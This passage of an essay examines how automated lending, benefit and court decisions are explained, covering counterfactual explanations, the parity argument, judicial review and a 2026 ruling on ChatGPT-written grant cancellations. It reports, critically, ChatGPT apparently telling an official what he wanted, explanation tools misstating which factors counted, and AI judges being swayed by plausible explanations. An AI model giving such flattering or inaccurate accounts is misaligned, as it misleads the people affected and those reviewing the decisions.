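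If every factor scores 0, either nothing will help or the applicant must change several things together. At the bank that refuses anyone with either the postcode or a recent move, both facts would score 0, even though changing both would get Ruth her loan. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants in her position that a single change may not be enough.

When nothing the applicant does would change the decision, they suggest the lender could withhold the explanation and alert its developers or a regulator. Alerting someone is a good idea, but withholding the explanation could do harm. In another of their examples, a model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. A letter telling a 63-year-old to save more would mislead her, but she still has a strong interest in knowing that she was refused because of her age, since she might want to challenge the decision.

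### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of a man who didn't get a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. According to *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), Martens and Provost introduced these counterfactual explanations in 2014, and Wachter and colleagues popularized them. A correct counterfactual avoids the mistake in the housing letter, because a change that would reverse the decision must remove every sufficient reason for it.

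There are usually many such changes, so the software looks for the smallest. That requires a way to compare, say, pounds of income with years at an address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies, and adding up the results:

distance = Σ |new value − old value| / typical spread.

The typical spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between each person's value and the median value.

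Suppose a lender would approve an applicant if she earned £6,000 more or had lived at her address for two more years. To choose which change to put in her rejection letter, the lender divides each one by the spread of that value among its customers and picks the smaller result. If the spreads are £12,000 for income and five years for address, the results are 0.5 and 0.4, so the lender advises her to wait. Another lender with the same decision rule, but with spreads of £15,000 and four years among its customers, would get 0.4 and 0.5 and advise her to earn more. Neither calculation takes account of whether she can easily get a pay rise.

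Counterfactuals can expose a factor that shouldn't affect a decision. Wachter and colleagues fitted a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race. They then searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. Only the exam score changed for the three white students, but for the two black students, race also changed to white. A black student who received that explanation would have good grounds for a complaint.

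However, the search looks for the smallest change, which may not be the most revealing one. If a slightly higher exam score alone had been the smallest change that would alter the prediction, race would not have appeared in the explanation, even if race had lowered the prediction. Software that considers only changes the applicant can make will leave race out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such advice could lead people to believe the outcome depended on things under their control.

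### What the advice assumes about people's lives

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind both counterfactual explanations and the lists of principal reasons that American lenders send.

One assumption is that changing a number in the model corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose an applicant could get a loan by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. If she takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her length of employment falls to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise from her current employer, both numbers improve, so she might need less than the extra $5,000. To act safely, she needs to know what to leave alone as well as what to change, and a letter that omitted length of employment wouldn't tell her that changing jobs was a risk.

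The housing case has a similar problem. The family could sell its home to remove that bar, but the money from the sale might put its assets back over the limit. A complete letter would give two true reasons, but the most obvious way to deal with one could make the other worse.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to reach but not how to reach it. They propose recommending actions instead, using a causal model of how one change leads to others. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats facts as independent, but they think accurate causal models are hard to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them. That defence is reasonable if the applicant only wants to know what the lender's calculation depended on. It is weaker when the lender's letter includes advice, because the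 applicant bears the consequences if the advice fails.

As the example of the pay rise and the two-year wait suggests, it is also wrong to assume that the data provide a sensible scale for comparing different changes. The difficulty of a change also differs between people. Moving house, for example, may be easy for a single renter and very hard for a parent with children at school.

The advice also assumes that nothing else in the applicant's life depends on the same facts. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance. Staying in his current job might get him the loan, but the loan would be a poor reason to give up the better insurance.

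Finally, people assume that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and never penalises them for moving in the recommended direction. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five, so someone who stays too long could lose the benefit. A lender also sets interest rates, so a borrower told how to qualify for an expensive loan may not learn how to qualify for a cheap one. The lender could choose to explain whichever loan earns it the most.

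Lenders regularly refit their models, which can make good advice out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites research showing that a change that works for one model may fail for another equally accurate one, and that advice can also fail when the data shift. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve an applicant who made the suggested changes even if it had since changed its model. A promise without a time limit would be hard on lenders, since a loan that looked safe before a recession may not look safe during one. But a lender could put an expiry date in the letter so that the applicant would know how long she had.

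Applicants could also test their own ideas. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. They think a single counterfactual is a poor tool for finding errors in data or computation, because the person can't choose which fact it concerns. If Ruth suspected that the bank had recorded a missed payment by mistake, she could run the model without it and see whether the result changed. She could also test a different postcode. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough answers would reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. A limit on queries reduces that risk, although applicants could pool their results.

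### How much detail a reader can use

A complete explanation can be too long to be useful. Some learned models use hundreds of inputs, and most applicants would struggle with a letter that covered them all. According to the official commentary on the American credit rules, cited by Arunkumar V, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Wachter and colleagues mention the finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory.

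A limit of four can still be too low. In the experiment's refusals with four or more sufficient reasons, a person had to change 4.5 facts on average to get approved. The research on memory doesn't strongly support leaving any of them out, because people can reread a letter or take it to an adviser.

An explanation can be useful without being complete. In the experiment, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations left out part of the full set of reasons. A letter from Ruth's own bank that mentioned only her postcode would be similar, since changing her postcode would be enough to change the decision. But a complete explanation may contain only facts that nobody can change.

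Listing every fact would make any explanation recourse-valid whenever recourse exists, but it isn't a solution either, so Arunkumar V also measured what share of the cited facts belonged to a real reason. When asked for every rule, the small models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and that share fell for ten of the eleven models.

Often the most useful addition is a sentence about how the reasons fit together. The housing authority could write:

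> We refused your application for two separate reasons. Your assets are over $100,000, and you own a home you could live in. You would need to change both. If you sell the home, the money may count towards your assets.

This is about as long as the original explanation, and the family can see that dealing with one problem won't be enough. An authority could put the full list of facts on a second page for anyone who wants to check them.

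Little direct evidence exists about what people do with such letters. Arunkumar V had six small language models play the part of applicants and choose which facts to change. The models chose enough changes in 1% to 4% of trials when they read only one of several reasons, and in 11% to 96% when they read all of them. Real applicants may behave quite differently. For example, they might call to ask whether anything else was wrong.

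Studies of people have mostly looked at simpler cases. Arunkumar V cites one which found that, when a refusal had a single reason, a plain list of reasons helped people get a different result as often as counterfactuals did. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews other experiments and finds mixed support for counterfactuals. In one, people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

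### Do some groups get fuller explanations?

If a short letter can leave out the reason an applicant needs, it matters whether some groups get shorter letters than others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario fixed the decision, and five models each explained it twice, once for each of two people who differed only in their name or another sign of their gender, race, age or religion.

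The two explanations differed by 30 words on average, and also in tone, certainty and reading level. All these differences were statistically significant, but that means very little because Veldanda ignored which person got the longer explanation and tested only whether the typical difference was above zero. It will be above zero whenever a model words its answers differently. Two names from the same group might have produced differences just as large, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

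The results that take direction into account are more informative. On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained about one more separate point. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer separate points than those for Christians. Explanations for racial minorities and white people did not differ significantly. Of the 25 comparisons, 4 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The result for Muslims also came from only eight scenarios, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

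Qwen3 32B occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Telling it to give everyone equally detailed explanations didn't significantly reduce the differences in length. An employer that used such a model could leave one candidate with almost nothing to act on, even if the differences favoured no group overall.

A longer explanation isn't necessarily better, and Veldanda measured the text with software, not human ratings. A more useful test would be to take refusals with several known reasons, vary the applicant's name, and count how often the explanation gave enough of those reasons to act on.

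### Trust and appeals

Explanations also affect how people feel about a decision. Researchers from two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation.

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explaining how the AI worked and explaining how it reached its recommendation both raised trust. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the first kind and 4.33 with the second.

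The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. That is reasonable, since a court that explains itself does treat people better than one that doesn't. But a litigant can't tell from a general account of how the AI works whether the AI made a mistake in her case, and the general account still discouraged appeals almost as much as the more specific explanation.

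A drop in appeals is good only if the people who stop appealing were rightly ruled against. Imagine that a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that half of each group would appeal without an explanation. If an explanation reduces both shares to 40%, there will be 100 fewer appeals, including 10 from people who should have won. A better explanation might lead 70 of the 100 wronged people to appeal, but only 270 of the other 900. The court would then hear 340 appeals instead of 500 and correct more of its mistakes. The Dublin participants all imagined losing, but the study didn't compare correct decisions with mistaken ones, so it can't show which of these effects its explanations would have.

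An agency that wants fewer appeals therefore has a reason to write reassuring explanations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns against after-the-fact justifications designed to discourage appeals, and notes that officials can write those without a machine. It suggests that the system that explains a decision should also help people challenge it, by telling them the deadline, the steps to take and what further evidence would strengthen their case. Daniel might then learn that his doctor could still send test results, which would help him more than a description of the software.

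### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

An explanation might help an official catch more mistakes in a machine's recommendation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI system's advice. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% of the time with them.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The published figures are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of nearly 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The measure also counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a clear fall wouldn't have shown that people were better at finding its mistakes. Participants' confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

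Explanations can make mistakes harder to spot. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judge other models' answers. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected it about 13 percentage points less often on average. An ordinary explanation misled them as much as one written to persuade. The share of wrong answers they called definitely incorrect fell from 27% to between 17% and 19%. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

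These judges were machines, and people may react differently. But as a simple precaution, an agency that uses a model to review refusals could have the model assess each file before it sees the explanation. A human reviewer could then start with the cases where the model's answer differs from the original decision.

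## Should learned systems be held to the standard set for human reasons?

Machine explanations often leave out factors that affected the decision, and the person who receives one can rarely tell. But people also misreport why they decided things, and courts accept their reasons anyway. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that it is inconsistent to ask more of a program than of the official it replaces. This parity argument has four steps:

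1. The law accepts people's stated reasons for consequential decisions, although people often don't know what caused their decisions.
2. Learned systems can supply reasons that are at least as good.
3. Equally serious decisions call for equally good reasons, whoever or whatever makes them.
4. Learned systems therefore owe the people they affect no more than human decision-makers do.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill sets out a shorter version of the argument. Its first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, nobody should worry that AI ought to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. That seems the right one to challenge, because one can accept everything psychologists have found about human self-knowledge and still ask why machines shouldn't be held to a higher standard.

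### What people know about their own reasons

The best-known evidence for the first step is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that *Accountability of AI Under the Law* cites. In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

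Another experiment in the review was closer to a hiring decision. Students read a file about a woman who had applied for a job and rated qualities such as her intelligence and her sympathy for others. The researchers varied facts in the file, including whether she had spilled coffee at an interview, to measure how much each fact changed the ratings. For most of the ratings, the students' accounts of what had influenced them bore little relation to the real effects. But their accounts closely matched the guesses of other people, who had not read the file and were asked what would influence such a rating. Both groups were accurate only about the intelligence rating.

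Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their decisions by drawing on common beliefs about what affects such decisions, much as an outsider would. Language models' explanations of their own decisions look similar in this respect. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations written by other models were about 90% as useful as a model's own.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. They explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing details that only the rejected face had.

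These experiments support a weaker claim than the parity argument needs. People choose stockings in seconds, without hearing arguments about them first. A planning inspector who refuses permission because a site floods has usually read a report on the flooding, heard from both sides and written down a finding. The inspector may misjudge how much the flooding counted, or may have disliked the applicant, but is unlikely to have invented the flooding evidence afterwards. The students' success with intelligence also suggests that people report best on factors everyone expects to matter, so their reports may be less useful to an applicant who suspects that an unexpected factor, such as prejudice, affected the decision.

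People also seem to overrate how well they understand each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think this is why people demand more transparency from algorithms than from judges, recruiters or doctors. That may explain why a double standard is popular, but it doesn't settle whether one is justified.

### The case for a single standard

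In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. John Zerilli and colleagues criticised this demand in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They thought the committee and others wanted access to a program's inner workings, which nobody asks of a judge.

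Zerilli and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires without describing the underlying mechanism. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be far longer and explain less. They think we explain public decisions in the same way, and that courts see only part of what goes on. A judge may decide what is fair and then search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

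Some people would accept an explanation of a program's decision that says how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. Banks and insurers already give both kinds of explanation.

This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because an insurer that reports how much each factor counted makes a claim about causes, and the tools that produce such reports are often wrong. On complex lending models, the LIME tools that Blattner and colleagues tested chose reasons hardly better than random ones. So whether the second step of the parity argument is true depends on the model and the tool.

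Zerilli and colleagues also concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in using it otherwise. They didn't extend this to explanation, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. But algorithms can be more transparent in one respect, because an auditor can run the same decision again with one fact changed.

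### The case for asking more of machines

Philosophers who defend a double standard begin with cases where an explanation in terms of beliefs leaves out what matters. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Saying that the program "believed" this would leave out something investigators also needed to know, that the design let the program act on a single sensor.

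Engineers can inspect and change a program's design, which nobody can do with an official's brain. They are also responsible for that design in a way that nobody is for how an official's brain works. These are good reasons to give investigators more access to a program than they could have to a person. But they don't show that Ruth should receive the design of the bank's model, since she could read all of it without learning why the bank refused her.

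A second argument is that some programs have nothing resembling a reason. A program that recognises dogs may depend on a combination of pixel values that no one can put into words. Saying that it decided because of the ears may be a poor guide to what it does with the next picture. This is less of a problem for credit and benefit decisions because people understand inputs such as debts and postcodes. But a model with hundreds of inputs may still combine them in ways that have no ordinary name.

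### Neurons, weights and reasons

Slosser's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), which summarises a longer argument he made with colleagues, is the clearest defence of a single standard by a lawyer. He points out that officials must give the legal basis for a decision, so that the person affected can challenge it or apply again, but never have to explain how their brains produced it. He wants automated decisions to meet "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less". An agency would then remain fully responsible for a decision however it was produced, and people could question the agency about it in ordinary language.

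Górski made the same comparison, and the same reply applies. Ruth doesn't need the model's weights, but she does need to know whether her postcode counted. Which facts affected the result is a separate question from how the mechanism works or what the legal grounds were. A court can ask it about an official without mentioning neurons, as the US Supreme Court did when it examined why the Commerce Secretary had added a question to the census. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* also compares bits with neurons, but concludes that legal explanations typically concern how particular factors affected the outcome. It recommends holding AI to a similar standard to people for now, and leaves open a different one later.

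Slosser may also set the human standard too low. He describes a typical refusal of a benefit as standard text that gives the rules, followed by a vague statement that the applicant didn't meet them. Many refusals do look like that, but a Canadian court could set one aside if it ignored the applicant's main argument, and Danish law requires an official's explanation to be truthful and tied to the particular case. Slosser admits that his approach might entrench officials' reluctance to go into detail.

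He proposes a test in which a person and a program each draft a decision, and a senior official who doesn't know which is which finalises the more convincing draft. This would show whether the program writes as well as the staff do, but not whether its reasons were faithful. A persuasive writer who didn't know the real reasons might win every time.

### Whether an opaque prediction respects the person

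Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, reject the parity argument because they think giving reasons is part of treating people with respect. An agency that explains itself treats the person as someone who can understand and assess what it is doing to her. If it relies on a prediction nobody can explain, it fails to treat her this way, even if the prediction is correct.

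Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and won't say why. Instead she explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how careful she is to avoid bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but the claimant still doesn't know why he was refused. They think an agency does much the same when it describes how it built and tested a model but gives no reason for the individual result.

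One reply to the claim that people are black boxes too distinguishes the cause of an action from the reason a person acted on. Suppose a woman who can't digest milk turns down a slice of cake because she thinks it contains some. She may be wrong about the cake, and someone can correct her, but the milk was still her reason. A description of her neurons would contain no reason. On this view, administrative law is concerned with the reasons people act on, which people can usually report and inscrutable programs can't.

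This is a good answer to the comparison with neurons, but it doesn't address the stocking experiment. Shoppers who praised the fabric believed they were giving their real reasons, but the position of the stockings had influenced them. Although Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, they treat these as occasional exceptions in a generally trustworthy practice. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that false reasons are routine in some kinds of judgment.

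Sarid and Ben-Zvi conclude only that using an inscrutable model has a moral drawback, which greater accuracy may often justify. They exclude models that people can interpret and predictions that people can check for themselves, such as a face match. Their longer-term worry draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people believe they could find out how things work if they wished to. They raise the possibility that people would lose this belief about their own government if agencies used inscrutable predictions widely enough.

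In EU law, the duty to give reasons assumes a human decision-maker and guards against known human flaws, according to Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), which describes a talk by the legal scholar Melanie Fink. Programs have different flaws. An official who must write reasons may notice a gap in her own thinking, but writing a letter about a scoring model's output does not change the score. Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) concludes that the duty is a useful starting point for AI but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, then in draft, settled them. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), which compares national reports, finds that automation has transformed such guarantees without neutralising them.

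### Questioning people and holding them to their answers

People can explain their decisions later even if nobody planned for it, as a doctor can with a diagnosis she made months ago. A scoring model's decision can be explained later only if somebody saved the necessary information and built a tool to explain it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* adds that a program can't refine its explanation when a new issue comes up unless it has more data. For example, if nobody recorded applicants' ages, it is hard to check whether the model inferred them from shopping habits.

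In practice, the people who most want to question an official seldom can. American courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, and English judges usually review decisions from written documents. A language model will answer as many questions as it is asked, but its answers are further explanations of itself that someone still has to test.

Unlike learned systems, people tend to act on reasons after giving them. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, participants who saw the same pairs of faces again tended to choose the face they had mistakenly defended. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated political statements, and many then explained views they hadn't expressed. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted toward those views, especially if they had given reasons for them.

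An official who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may give experience more weight next time, even if something else decided the first case. Colleagues will criticise her if she hires someone with less experience. An explanation tool has no such effect on the model it describes. If it wrongly names age as the reason for a prediction, it can repeat that mistake indefinitely without the model ever starting to use age.

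This is an advantage of human reasons, but it mainly benefits later applicants. Ruth has already been refused, and it doesn't help her that the official who misreported the reason will follow it from now on. Criticism also works only when someone can see the inconsistency. Colleagues on a hiring panel might notice it, but people who each receive one letter won't.

Developers can also hold a program to its stated reasons more strictly than a person can hold herself to hers. If a bank uses a readable scorecard, it applies the same rule it states, so it can't depart from that rule by accident. Luo and colleagues' method makes a language model decide again using only the facts its explanation cited. A lender could promise to approve any applicant who makes the change it recommends. None of these happens by default, so a standard for machines would have to require them.

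### Running the decision again

People can't rerun a decision with one fact changed. The nearest equivalent is to send employers pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. Such experiments can reveal discrimination across many employers, but they can't show whether one real applicant lost a job because of her name.

The bank can run Ruth's file through its model with a different postcode. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* recommends this kind of test and notes that it needn't reveal the model's internal design. If changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, a court may not need to know anything more about how the model works. Juries don't have to give reasons, partly because public pressure might push them towards popular but wrong verdicts. Programs aren't subject to that pressure, so this justification doesn't apply to them.

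We are also lenient towards people partly out of respect for their privacy. Tracing an official's hidden motives would mean going through her messages or asking about her private life, which most people would accept only with strong grounds for suspicion. An auditor can rerun a scoring model without intruding on anyone, provided the applicants' files stay confidential.

Reruns have limits too. A language model needs many because its answers vary, and someone must save the exact model and inputs. To check for discrimination, firms may have to collect sensitive facts such as race. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* argues that the law should let them do so but bar them from using the data for anything else.

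Being able to rerun a learned system's decisions weakens the third step of the parity argument. It is reasonable to hold equally serious decisions to the same standard if the same checks are available for all of them. But we accept an official's unverified account mainly because nothing better is available. If a bank can easily check whether its letter is true, an official's inability to do the same is a poor excuse for not checking.

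A double standard doesn't wrong a scoring model, but it could leave applicants worse off if the extra demands led an agency to abandon an accurate model and return to less accurate officials. Zerilli and colleagues fear this outcome in the fields that have most to gain from AI. This is a good argument against demanding the impossible, such as a complete account of a large neural network in plain words, but a weak one against requiring an agency to rerun a decision a few hundred times.

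### One model, many decisions

Suppose 20 officials each decide 1,000 disability claims a year, and two of them always side with the agency's consultant when doctors disagree. Their habit affects at most 2,000 claims. If Daniel gets one of these two officials and asks for a review by a randomly chosen colleague, he has a 1 in 19 chance of getting the other. If a single model with the same habit decides all 20,000 claims, running it again will give him the same answer.

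Zerilli and colleagues answer arguments from scale by pointing out that some people, such as supreme court judges, also make decisions that affect millions. They argue that higher stakes should raise the standard for people and machines alike. This reply is fair but incomplete, because part of the problem with a model is that it repeats the same mistakes, and a second opinion from the same model cannot catch them.

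Scale also makes checking cheaper. If an audit of the model costs £100,000, that comes to £5 per claim, and correcting the fault once corrects it for everyone. Checking 20 officials would take 20 investigations, and investigators would learn little about one official from studying another. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* notes that explanation takes time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't. By this reasoning, a new system that decides thousands of cases should get the most scrutiny.

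Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody can punish a program. They answer that punishment exists to correct human motives, which a program doesn't have. But the firm that owns the program does have motives, and a standard still has to guard against them. A lender, for example, may choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, or even build a model to fool its auditors.

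### Where judicial review fits and where it strains

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, concluded in a November 2025 lecture to government lawyers that English courts already have some of the tools they need to deal with these systems (Sales 2025, *AI and Public Law*). They can ask whether an authority had the legal power to hand a decision to a program, whether it considered the right factors, and whether it treated the program's output as final when the law required it to keep an open mind. He doubts that AI is currently suited to judgments such as whether someone is of good character.

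Court procedure is less suited to challenging opaque systems. Claims for judicial review rely on written evidence, usually without experts, cross-examination or orders to disclose documents. Claimants must act promptly and normally within three months, which may be too short for an outsider to work out what is wrong with such a system. Sales suggests that courts should admit more expert evidence, extend the time limit where appropriate, and expect authorities to be open about how a system works before a claim begins.

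He also notes that the courts have no formal process for examining a group of claims that depend on the same algorithm. He suggests pilot cases or group litigation, but is cautious about letting judges review a whole system for unfairness. In 2021 the Supreme Court warned that such a test could require statistical work that courts are not well equipped to do. This caution is understandable, but it would exclude some of the best evidence about a learned system, because an influence that changes 4 decisions in every 100 will hardly ever be visible in one claimant's file.

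Sales's most useful proposal is to shift the burden of explanation to the public authority. If there are signs of a problem across a system, the court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, not just how it decided the case at hand. The authority has this information, and courts already draw conclusions against a party who could call a witness and doesn't. If a public lender had refused Ruth, she would not have to prove something only the lender could test.

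He also gives two reasons for keeping people involved that would hold even if a system explained its refusals with perfect accuracy. A hearing gives someone the experience of being listened to by another person, who may sympathise. And a model that predicts people's behaviour from their past takes no account of their capacity to change.

### The human criteria applied to machines

The courts' main requirements for human reasons are that they should be intelligible, deal with the key issues, resolve major conflicts in the evidence, date from the time of the decision, and be the real ones. A reviewer would check them differently for a person and a learned system:

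| Criterion | Checking a person's reasons | Checking a learned system's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | Read the letter | Read it, and try the standard wording on ordinary readers |
| Covers the key issues | Compare the letter with the arguments and the file | Also check whether the system received each issue as an input |
| Resolves conflicts | Look for a ground for preferring one side | Also swap the conflicting evidence and rerun |
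| Given at the time | Look for a record from before the challenge | Check the saved model, inputs and explanation settings |
| The real reasons | Look for outside evidence, such as emails | Change cited and uncited facts and rerun |

The requirement that reasons be intelligible applies to learned systems with little change. Slosser and Zerilli and colleagues are right that a technical printout would be no more help to the person who receives it than a brain scan. A firm that sends the same wording to thousands of people can also test whether they understand it. A few dozen volunteers could read the housing authority's letter and say what they would change about their circumstances. Their answers would show whether most of them thought that reducing their assets was enough.

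A duty to cover the key issues is harder for a machine to meet, because a person's reasons must respond to what the parties said, while a scoring model uses only its inputs. Sales expects that some people will always have relevant facts that nobody trained the algorithm to consider, and an official with discretion must not refuse to consider them. For machines, the duty must therefore include a way for people to raise such facts and get an answer from someone who can act on them. A language model can read the claimant's letter and answer it, but a reply that mentions an argument does not prove that the argument affected the result.

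The requirement to resolve conflicting evidence needs the most adaptation. A model that adds up points for Daniel's doctor and the consultant makes no finding on how long he can stand. An agency could require the system to state a finding on each major conflict before it decides the claim, and then use that finding throughout. Or it could follow Sales's suggestion of using AI to raise red flags, and have the program send files with conflicting evidence to an official. The second option is safer at present, at least for refusals, because the official can ask Daniel's doctor for the missing tests. But it would cost more, and officials would need enough time to do more than agree with the program.

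The rule against later reasons exists because people tend to defend what they have already done. A saved model behaves the same after a lawsuit as before it, so an explanation produced six months later can be as accurate as one produced the same day. Sales thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons for an automated decision if none were given at the time, but should examine them carefully. He thinks courts should still resist new reasons that replace those already given.

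That leniency should depend on good records. If the bank has since refitted its model, its new explanation may describe a different model from the one that decided Ruth's application, so the bank should have to keep the version it used. It should also have to choose its explanation tool and baseline in advance. If it uses a language model, it should also keep the instructions and the original output.

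Machines can be held to a higher standard than people on the requirement that the stated reasons be the real ones. Courts mostly assume that an official's stated reasons are real unless a claimant finds something like the census emails. With a learned system, an institution can test the reasons before it sends any letters, by checking that the cited facts affect the decision and searching for uncited facts that also do. These tests can't prove that nothing is missing, and they work better for a scoring model than for a language model, but a bank that has never run them doesn't know whether the reasons in its letters are true.

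The factor that led to a decision may still be a bad reason for it. Sales proposes that courts ask whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how well the system performs in use. A lender whose system considers recent moves would have to explain why moving helps predict whether someone will repay a loan, and compare the system's predictions with what borrowers later did. An official who relied on recent moves would have to defend the choice on much the same grounds, but would probably have fewer records of how often such judgments had been right.

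## Can a machine write the reasons for a decision that a person signs?

Courts treat an official's written reasons partly as evidence that the official weighed the case. This made sense when someone had to read a file to write well about it. The best of Daniel's three letters cited a March entry in his doctor's notes, so whoever wrote it had presumably looked at them.

A language model can write that letter in seconds for an official who has opened none of the documents, so the letter would no longer show that the person who signed it had weighed anything.

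Daniel could receive the same words in different circumstances. If the official read both medical reports, made up her mind and dictated her reasons for the model to tidy up, the letter reports her reasoning. If she refused on instinct and then asked the model for reasons, the letter gives reasons the model made up. If the model recommended a refusal and she approved it unread, her only reason was that the model had recommended it.

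Judges in New York, Johannesburg and Cagliari all dealt with versions of this problem in 2026.

### Explanations in under 120 characters

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were suddenly cancelled. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) describes how two young men from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, chose which grants to cancel.

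The administration had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated each grant for its connection to the subject. One of the two men, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told it to answer yes or no and explain in less than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or read the grant applications.

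ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, although the Texas answer shows that it didn't always do so. Asking why each grant was *unrelated* to DEI would have been a simple check.

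Fox pasted the explanations into his lists of grants to cancel. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that a chatbot had written them. He asked the DOGE team to spare any grant whose explanation showed no real link to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". They rejected his advice and sent the cancellation letters themselves, with his name typed at the bottom. One version of the letter said that the recipient's grant no longer suited the agency's priorities and that the agency was redirecting money towards the president's agenda, but didn't mention DEI.

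McMahon ruled that the DOGE team had made the decisions without legal authority, and called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald claimed to have had the final say but couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. The government couldn't blame ChatGPT either, because officials who adopt a program's classifications make them the government's own. McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

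If McDonald had studied the grants and made up his own mind, the government would have had a better answer to the complaint that the wrong people had made the decision. The cancellations would still have been unconstitutional, because officials chose which grants to cancel based on the viewpoints and groups they associated with them. The chatbot probably made no difference to the result, since Fox would very likely have lost on the same grounds if he had written the explanations himself.

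The ruling makes officials responsible for machine-written reasons they use, but they can be responsible for those reasons without having done any reasoning themselves. ChatGPT's explanations legally became the government's once Fox relied on them, yet McMahon found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed the individual grants.

### An invented case and a stray sentence

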